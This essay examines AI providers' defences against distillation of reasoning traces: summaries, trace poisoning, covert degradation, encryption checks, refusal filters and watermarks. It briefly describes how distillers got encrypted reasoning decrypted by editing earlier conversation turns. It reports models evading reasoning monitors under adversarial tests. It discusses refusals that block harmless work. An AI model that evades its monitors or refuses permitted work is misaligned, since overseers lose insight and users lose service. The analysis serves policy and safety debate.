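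The researchers quoted by Schneier had to extract hidden traces to find the hazardous information in them. Anthropic now filters for such attempts, and accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. An auditor who wants to compare a model's reasoning with its answers would have to send much the same requests as a distiller.

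### Customers who pay for text they can't read

On Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, customers can't avoid the charge for hidden reasoning by turning the reasoning off. They may also pay for it more than once, because on the newest models Anthropic charges for usable reasoning as input each time their software sends it back. If Claude writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and the software sends them back in each of the next ten requests, they add 80,000 input tokens in total, although caching reduces the price.

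A customer who can read the trace can see whether the model used 8,000 tokens because the problem was hard or because it kept repeating the same steps. Without the trace, the customer can still ask for less effort or limit the model's tokens, but has to judge the effect from the answers.

Poisoning could also raise customers' bills if a provider charged by the token, since they would pay for the extra junk text that antidistillation sampling produces.

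In *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a developer on Google's forum objects to paying for reasoning and a hidden safety prompt when the model refuses a request on safety grounds. Anthropic's customers can now face a similar charge because of the company's defences against distillation.

### Builders of permitted student models

A provider may allow some customers to train models on its output and forbid others. If permitted customers get only summaries of the reasoning, the models they train also perform worse. 许 reports an Anthropic test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of them, while one trained on summarized reasoning solved 71.8%, leaving 44% more problems unsolved. Anthropic's own teams can use the raw traces to train smaller models, so this loss falls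 on outsiders.

A developer with permission to train on a model's traces might not know that anyone had poisoned them and might spend weeks looking for a fault in its own training. Poisoned replies that users post online could also end up in the training data of a university group that has never dealt with the provider.

Other defences also affect legitimate users. Anthropic's newest models refuse some requests that could help develop competing AI models, and the company warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger these refusals. In February, Anthropic also tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, because distillers had often used those programmes to open fraudulent accounts. Honest students and small firms therefore have to prove more to get access.

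### One percentage point

Summaries don't change the model's answers, but methods that poison a trace during generation can. In the main test of antidistillation sampling, the mild setting lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89%. That sounds small, but it means 11 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 10, so errors rise by a tenth. If accuracy starts at a and falls by d, errors rise by the fraction

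d / (1 − a)

so the same loss matters more for a better model.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors per 1,000 answers | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 300 to 310 | 3% |
| 90% | 89% | 100 to 110 | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 10 to 20 | 100% |

A small loss of accuracy does more harm in agents, because one mistake can spoil everything after it. If a task has 20 steps and each must succeed, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes 82% of its tasks, while one that gets 98% right finishes 67%.

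A one-point fall can also hide larger changes. If five out of 100 answers go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right, the score drops by only one point, but a customer who relied on those five finds that the product no longer works. The owner could easily miss the problem, since chance alone typically moves a score of 90% by about a point on a test of 1,000 questions.

### Programs that stop working

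Anthropic's defences also affect customers who never look at the reasoning. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print an encrypted block of reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that came before it. In response, according to the help article *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's system now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block are the same as when Claude wrote it, and returns an error if they aren't. On several models the check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts that use Anthropic's API.

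Many legitimate programs also edit conversations by condensing old messages to save space, inserting reminders or changing the available tools halfway through a task. Anthropic offers alternatives to some of these edits and thinks condensing is probably the most common reason developers have to change their code. Developers can avoid the error these edits cause by letting the system drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then write many more tokens, so Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap.

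Dropping a model's earlier reasoning can also make its answers worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes, including a caching optimization that dropped earlier reasoning. That change was unrelated to distillation, and because the other two also contributed to the complaints, they don't show how much harm it did by itself.

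Developers now also lose reasoning when they delete private data. According to the technical guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, a developer who removes a password or a customer's personal details from a conversation must also remove every block of reasoning after the point where that data first appears. If the password appears in the third message of fifty, the developer loses almost all the reasoning. The developer can't keep the harmless blocks, because they are all encrypted and there is no way to see which ones mention the password.

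Encrypted reasoning had caused failures before the new check. Anthropic's January incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), describes requests that failed because of invalid signatures on reasoning blocks. The company advised customers not to mix traffic between its own service and the Amazon and Google clouds until it had fixed the fault. In September, *thinking blocks cannot be modified が出るときに起きていたこと* (claudehowto, 2026) collected four user reports of Claude Code sessions that broke because a reasoning block had changed. In one, the user had only switched models partway through, and every later message produced the same error. The writer had not reproduced the faults, and four reports are too few to show how common they are.

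### Wrongly blocked requests

The two-stage filter against reasoning extraction follows a design that Anthropic had already used against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first can be oversensitive because customers see a refusal only if the second also flags the content.

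Both 许 and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) give the filter's false-positive rate as below 0.1%, but neither specifies what it is a share of. By the usual definition, it is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks. Some people use the term for the share of blocked requests that were legitimate, which is a very different number. Suppose customers send a million legitimate requests and distillers make 5,000 attempts at extraction, all of which the filter blocks. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, the two readings give these results:

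| What the 0.1% is a share of | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of all blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 1,000 | 17% |
| Blocked requests | 5 | 0.1% |

Anthropic probably means the first. If wrong blocks happened at random, an agent that made 200 requests in one task would have up to an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

Refusals probably aren't spread randomly across users. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists ordinary instructions that set off the filter, such as asking for a "reasoning" field in structured output or a scratchpad section before the answer. Such an instruction may sit in a tool description that the developer has forgotten. One product might then have most of its requests refused while thousands of others have none, and the overall refusal rate could still be below 0.1%.

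Anthropic might not count those failures as false positives. Its definition of the category covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply, whatever the user's intent, so blocking an honest developer who asks for this may count as correct. If so, more honest customers are refused than the false positive rate suggests.

Legitimate users also pay when their requests are refused. Under an earlier version of *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal that came before any output was free and didn't count towards a customer's usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for such refusals and counted them towards the limits in categories where it measures few false positives, including this one. The company says it does this to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

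The charge is small for most customers. If each of the 1,000 blocked requests contained 50,000 tokens, and input cost $10 per million tokens, they would cost $500. A million such requests would cost $500,000 in input alone. The developer's time is likely to cost more than the charge. Anthropic's system can automatically retry some other kinds of refused requests on another model it recommends, but it recommends none for this kind, so the developer has to find the instruction that triggered the refusal and rewrite it.

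Anthropic acknowledges these problems. According to 许, the company also says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers.

### What providers reply

Anthropic claims that summaries keep the key ideas, and a short example in its developer guide supports this. Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, and the summary includes every division, so a reader could check each step. Summaries of longer reasoning have to omit more, but many customers don't need the omitted detail. Anthropic suggests asking for a brief explanation or the evidence behind a result, and a good source is more useful to someone checking a fact than the model's reasoning about it.

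Providers also argue that raw traces can expose private or dangerous material. Anthropic has tied reasoning from some models to the account that produced it, partly so that a leaked transcript doesn't reveal private information in the reasoning. Researchers have extracted hazardous material, so the concern is not only theoretical. But it is a better reason to withhold particular passages than to withhold a proof or the history of a software bug. A provider might reply that filters would miss some dangerous passages.

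Lastly, a trace is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, so a clean trace doesn't prove good behaviour. OpenAI found that models in the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers had told them to. It saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But these limits are a poor argument for replacing traces with summaries, which have all the gaps of the original and add others. OpenAI still monitors raw reasoning and calls keeping it monitorable a core research goal.

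### Narrower defences

Providers could reduce these losses by showing raw traces to customers whose identity and purpose they have verified. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its safety filters. It gives some users models without certain restrictions after staff have examined their organization's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. Auditors and developers of high-risk agents would benefit most. Independent researchers might struggle to pass verification, and distillers would try to gain access, as they did with start-up and education accounts.

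A quota would limit the damage. A hundred traces a month would help a developer debug an agent but would be too few to train a student model well. The quota works only alongside vetting, because the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February could have collected 2.4 million traces a month with the same quota, while twenty fake accounts that got past vetting would collect 2,000.

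A provider can also alter output only for suspected distillers. Suppose it serves a million legitimate requests with a model that is right 90% of the time. Mild poisoning that lowers accuracy by one percentage point for everyone adds 10,000 wrong answers. Strong poisoning that lowers accuracy to 70%, applied by mistake to 0.1% of those requests, adds only 200. In this example, selective poisoning gives legitimate users fewer wrong answers if it affects fewer than 5% of their requests.

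Staying below 5% may be harder than one would expect from Anthropic's rate. Its filter is designed to catch explicit attempts to extract reasoning, but many distillers ask ordinary questions. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst could easily write that, and it looks suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. The harm also falls on a few people. A wrongly flagged customer would get three wrong answers in ten and, unlike a customer who is refused, would have no warning.

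If a developer only needs an alert, the provider could run the developer's check on the raw trace and return just the result. Without seeing the reasoning, the developer could still stop an agent that planned to delete a database. A single alert gives a distiller almost nothing to train on, but a distiller who could write unlimited checks might reconstruct a trace from many results, so the provider would have to limit the number of checks.

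## Whether it is right to serve degraded reasoning on purpose

Every defence against distillation disadvantages legitimate users in some way, but that doesn't always make it wrong. A company may sell a worse product than it could, provided that customers know what they are buying. Whether a defence is acceptable therefore depends largely on what the provider does to the reasoning and what it lets customers believe about it. In the ticket problem, the provider could do any of four things.

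| What the provider does | What the customer sees | False belief this may create |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the trace | £126 | None, if the customer knows that the reasoning is hidden |
| Summarizes it openly | "Summary: applied the group discount and worked out the total." £126 | That the summary omits nothing important |
| Makes it worse | A rambling calculation that ends at £126 | That this is the model's best work |
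| Displays a substitute | A tidy calculation, headed "Reasoning", that the model never wrote | That these steps produced the answer |

Withholding reasoning may be unhelpful, but it doesn't mislead a customer who knows about it. A summary presented as a summary is also honest if it is accurate, but some aren't. Weijin Research (2026), a Chinese technology publication, reports that researchers who extracted hidden traces found differences between the summaries and the reasoning behind them. Sometimes the model had recognized a question from memory but still wrote out what looked like a full solution. A provider that worsens a trace or displays a substitute needs a better justification, because it intends the change to go unnoticed.

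### A genuine record of worse reasoning

In antidistillation sampling, the model reasons with the altered text, because it continues from each token the software picks. The same is true of DOGe and CALA. A provider that uses these methods can truthfully call the trace a record of how the model reached its answer. The provider misleads customers only if it lets them think the trace shows the model's best reasoning.

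With PART, TraceGuard and the technical rewrites, the model reasons normally, but the user sees a different text from the one that produced the answer. In the PART version of the ticket problem, "The group pays £126" appears before the calculation that produces the total. A customer who wants an explanation may not mind. Mathematicians publish proofs that are much tidier than their scrap work, and this is not generally considered dishonest. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model had doubts needs the original reasoning, and TraceGuard may have deleted the relevant sentence. Rewritten text can be an honest explanation of an answer but a false record of how the model reached it, so it matters whether the provider presents it as an explanation or as a record.

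A genuine reasoning record can also mislead, though this is an inference from the methods and not an experimental result. Li and colleagues describe DOGe's changes as "imperceptible to genuine users", but a reader will naturally take the doubts it adds as a sign that the model is unsure. A customer might then pay an expert to recheck a sound answer, losing money without noticing the manipulation.

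### Consent and the Fable 5 episode

Traces altered to hinder distillation work best if distillers don't notice the change, so Ma and colleagues require rewritten traces to pass "reasonable quality controls". But a provider often can't tell distillers from customers, and if it sends both the same altered text, it has to deceive both. Customers can agree to receive summaries by buying a service that openly offers them, but they can't agree in this way to a change that the provider hides.

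Anthropic found out in June 2026 how people react to secret degradation, though the case involved help with AI development, not traces sent to distillers. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card in which Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5's safety measures. When a request appeared to be aimed at building frontier language models, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user. It could change the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or add a small set of retrained weights.

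Anthropic expected the degradation to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If every organization sent the same amount of traffic, those affected would have had roughly 30% of their requests degraded. AI developers probably send more than average, so the real share would be lower, but the harm was still far more concentrated than the 0.03% figure suggests.

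Anthropic openly gave suspected distillers worse reasoning. According to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), it answered their requests with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told them it had done so.

The hidden safeguard lasted about a day. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the secrecy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and switched to the visible fallback. Developers using its API now also get a reason for each flagged request, according to Fortune (2026).

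The outcry doesn't prove that the policy was wrong, and some critics build models that compete with Anthropic's. But Goldman notes that AI safety experts who usually side with the company objected too. Any customer could share Willison's objection to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

### The owners' case

Ma and colleagues say that unauthorized distillation takes unfair advantage of the effort and money that go into a frontier model, and that unchecked copying can discourage innovation. Most people would accept that a company may protect expensive work, but this is no reason to prefer poisoning to withholding the trace, which also protects the work and deceives nobody. Li and colleagues also weaken the charge of unfairness by comparing distillation to learning skills by watching an expert, which people generally consider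 legitimate.

Owners can also argue that many distillers lied to get access. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may violate US wire fraud law and the country's main anti-hacking statute. Someone who obtains a service by fraud has little right to complain about its quality, and this is probably the best argument for giving a known distiller degraded reasoning. It doesn't apply to a university group that finds old transcripts online, because the group never accepted the terms or lied to anyone.

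In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, Lambert writes that the terms against building competing models have gone largely unenforced, and that what some Chinese labs do should be called jailbreaking or abuse. He agrees that nobody should be able to extract reasoning that a developer meant to hide. If he is right, a developer has a stronger complaint against a lab that tricks a model into decrypting its reasoning than against one that trains on text the developer chose to display, such as poisoned traces.

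The safety argument for poisoning is that copies may lack the original's safeguards, a risk the Frontier Model Forum emphasizes. A weaker copy is presumably less useful to someone planning a cyberattack. But poisoning doesn't give the copy any safeguards. In the Oxford experiments, the effect of mild poisoning largely wore off after RL, so a well-funded lab might end up with a copy that is nearly as capable and still has no safeguards. The owner would then have misled its customers for very little gain in safety.

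A better argument is that if poisoning removed the threat of distillation, companies could show full traces again. Savani and colleagues point out that this threat gives companies a reason to limit users' access, for example by truncating traces. Some researchers would welcome full traces for safety reasons. Jonas Geiping, one of the researchers who extracted the hidden traces, has suggested giving all users access to them so that many people could watch for misbehaviour. Weijin Research adds that this oversight is now concentrated in the companies that make the models.

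However, Geiping's proposal needs genuine traces, so it fits antidistillation sampling better than rewriting, which would show outsiders only what the provider had left in. With sampling, they would at least see the text that led to the answer, and they could learn to discount some of its oddities if the provider told them about the method. The argument also assumes that poison is strong enough to make a company feel safe, but few companies would have reason to feel safe after the tests against adaptive distillers.

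### People who never distilled anything

Weijin Research reports that users share logs of their agents' sessions on GitHub and Hugging Face, where others can collect them. Visible poisoned traces would spread the same way. A small team might train a mathematics tutor on a collection that includes them without knowing where the text came from.

The researchers who design these methods write little about the risk of contaminating public data. In their broader impact statement, Savani and colleagues expect their work to improve the security of frontier models and mention no harm to anyone else. Li and colleagues worry that aggressive defences could limit knowledge sharing and collaborative research, but they don't discuss this risk.

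Owners could plausibly reply that a few poisoned traces in a large collection would probably do little damage, but the main experiments don't test this, because they train students on sets in which every trace is altered. The reply is less reassuring for DOGe, which Li and colleagues also recommend for models with public weights. Every copy of such a model would produce altered traces, and the owner couldn't control how many ended up in other people's data.

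Degrading the reasoning on purpose may also harm people who use the student model. Ma and colleagues want to discourage distillation "by making the resulting student model unreliable", but a schoolchild who gets wrong answers from that model had no part in the copying.

One way to judge this harm is to compare the student's performance with what it would have been without the teacher. Under mild antidistillation sampling, the student still did much better than this baseline, so the owner had only withheld part of a benefit. But Savani and colleagues could also push the student below the baseline. An owner who does this leaves the distiller with a worse model than it started with, which most people would consider more serious than declining to help.

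The distiller shares the blame, since it should test a model before releasing it. Although a collapse in mathematics scores would be hard to miss, a weaker habit of checking answers might not show up in a benchmark. An undetected fault could then spread to other models. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's capabilities, others can distil from that developer's model.

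Ma and colleagues' hope of discouraging distillers is also hard to reconcile with secrecy. Distillers can't be deterred by a risk they have never heard of, so an owner who wants deterrence has to announce that it poisons some traces, and then customers find out as well.

### Competition and double standards

A defence against copying can also protect a company from ordinary competition. A Business Insider column, *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026), makes this point about the Fable 5 restrictions. Anthropic justified them by the threat from foreign adversaries, but they also applied to open-model developers in the United States and Europe. The column cites an MIT Sloan analysis which found that open models averaged 90% of closed models' performance and usually caught up within 13 weeks, compared with 27 a year earlier. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, compared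 with 87 cents for an open model from Xiaomi. Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, told Business Insider that the policy "does read as a business move".

A commercial motive doesn't make a defence wrong. As the column says, Anthropic doesn't owe its rivals a shortcut to its best technology. But refusing to serve a rival is different from sabotaging it. A timber merchant may refuse to supply a competing builder, but a merchant who sells the builder rotten beams as sound ones cheats the builder and endangers whoever moves into the house. This comparison is about ethics and doesn't address what competition law forbids.

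Other critics worry about who controls the research. Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, a nonprofit research group, complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would hold back academic research. A large lab can check suspicious traces by training student models on them and on clean traces and comparing the results, but a university group is less likely to have the money to do this. Poisoned traces may therefore do the most harm to the owner's least threatening competitors.

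The blogger alex000kim (2026) thought that whether people saw the decoy tools in the leaked Claude Code source as "smart defensive engineering or anti-competitive behavior" would probably depend on their view of distillation. CNAS addresses a different legal question, whether AI companies may share information about suspected distillers. It says uncertainty over antitrust law slows this sharing, and it asks the US authorities to confirm that sharing technical signals is acceptable. It cites a 2014 policy statement in which they accepted the sharing of cyber threat information, partly because that information didn't include competitively sensitive matters such as prices.

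That argument wouldn't obviously justify providers sharing a list of companies that should get degraded reasoning. If one of three leading providers wrongly suspected a start-up and all three degraded their service to it as a result, the start-up would lose access to good models without knowing why.

Critics also accuse the developers of hypocrisy. Kotlikov (2026), in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, writes that Anthropic built its models by ingesting the open internet and then treated anyone who did the same with its outputs as a thief. Distillation is also common among American companies. Lambert quotes Elon Musk's testimony in his case against OpenAI, in which Musk was asked whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI and replied, "Partly." Lambert believes that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or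 Gemini to some extent.

Unauthorized distillation could be wrong even if the developers who object to it are hypocrites. Anthropic's customers also accept terms before they use Claude, while most people who wrote the web pages in its training data had no agreement with it. This difference helps Anthropic answer the charge of hypocrisy if its objection is that distillers break their promises. It helps less if the objection is that they benefit from its work without permission, because many writers have the same grievance against AI developers. A developer that defends poisoning on this second ground should also accept it when writers and artists alter their own work to spoil AI training.

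### How much disclosure would fix

Kotlikov notes that Anthropic's usage policy bans distilling Claude and that its consumer terms forbid using Claude to build competing products. An ordinary customer wouldn't learn from these rules that the company may deliberately make a reply worse. Anthropic does tell developers in its documentation when they are getting summaries. In February 2026, it said that it was developing countermeasures that would work "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". A customer who relied on that statement and received poisoned traces would have good reason to feel cheated.

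The US Federal Trade Commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A company that sold access to a model's reasoning and delivered a substitute could plausibly violate that standard, though no regulator or court appears to have ruled on trace poisoning.

A general warning in the terms would help, but the Fable 5 case suggests that it wouldn't be enough. Anthropic had disclosed its hidden safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page document. Readers found the disclosure within hours and were still angry, because no user could tell whether a particular answer was affected. Suppose a provider discloses in its terms that it poisons 1% of traces. A customer who gets an odd trace can't tell whether the model is confused, the problem is hard or the provider has interfered. The warning gives customers a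 reason to doubt every trace, including the 99% that are genuine.

A provider known to degrade some replies in secret would also be less believable when it denies weakening its models. Some users had accused Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude, according to VentureBeat, which called the claims unproven and reported that Anthropic employees denied them.

Labeling each altered trace would remove the deception, but distillers would then know which traces to discard. Labels therefore suit summaries and visible fallbacks much better than poisoned traces. Even complete openness would not address the complaint about competition. When Anthropic made its Fable 5 safeguard visible, Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wrote that dropping these refusals entirely would have been much better.

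### The wrongly suspected customer

Poisoning only suspected distillers spares most customers, and it is easiest to justify when the suspicion is correct. But the Frontier Model Forum concedes that people also use each of the common distillation methods for harmless purposes. Suppose a researcher in mathematics education sends Claude 20,000 textbook problems and asks for full working. If the provider mistakes her for a distiller and secretly gives her strongly poisoned replies, she may publish a paper concluding that Claude is bad at school mathematics. If the provider refused her requests instead, she could appeal or use another model.

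Bystanders can share an account with a distiller. CNAS describes unauthorized resellers that mix distillation with ordinary requests for coding, translation and drafting. Legitimate routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many models, can use their own credentials with a provider instead of the customer's. A provider that poisoned every response to such an account would also harm customers who weren't distilling.

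How sure should a provider be before it acts? Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a distiller, g the good done by poisoning a distiller and h the harm done to an innocent customer. If only consequences matter, poisoning is justified when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × h, which means

p > h / (g + h)

If secretly poisoning an innocent customer does four times as much harm as poisoning a distiller does good, the provider needs to be more than 80% sure that the customer is a distiller. A visible refusal does less good, because the distiller learns that it has been caught and opens another account, but it does much less harm, because an innocent customer can complain. If the good falls by half and the harm by nine-tenths, the threshold drops to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a provider needs better evidence to act in secret, where mistakes are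 harder to correct. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to deceive an innocent customer would reject the calculation.

### Marking text without spoiling it

Fingerprinting avoids many of these objections because it aims to identify a copied model, not to damage it. Ma and colleagues formally require their watermark to leave both the teacher and the student about as accurate as before. A wrongly suspected customer would still get a usable answer, and so would people who use the student model. The owner could also tell customers that it marks its output but keep the key secret, so that distillers wouldn't learn how to remove the mark.

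Mapmakers have done something similar by adding small invented streets to catch anyone who copies their maps. An extra cul-de-sac seldom misleads a driver, though a misplaced bridge could. The harm a fingerprint does also depends on its design. A line such as "x137 = 666" could confuse someone checking a calculation, and the strongest statistical fingerprints made the teacher noticeably less accurate. A provider that rewrites a trace to add a watermark also shouldn't present it as the original.

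Li and colleagues object that watermarks, like security cameras, record a theft but don't stop it. A model's owner that finds its watermark in a foreign lab's model may also have no court willing to act. But evidence gives the accused lab something specific to answer, and a judge or regulator can ask whether the text came from a public dataset, whereas secret poisoning punishes a suspected lab before anyone has heard its side. Such evidence doesn't resolve the dispute over competition, however, since an owner could use it against a small start-up as easily as against a lab that opened thousands of fraudulent accounts.
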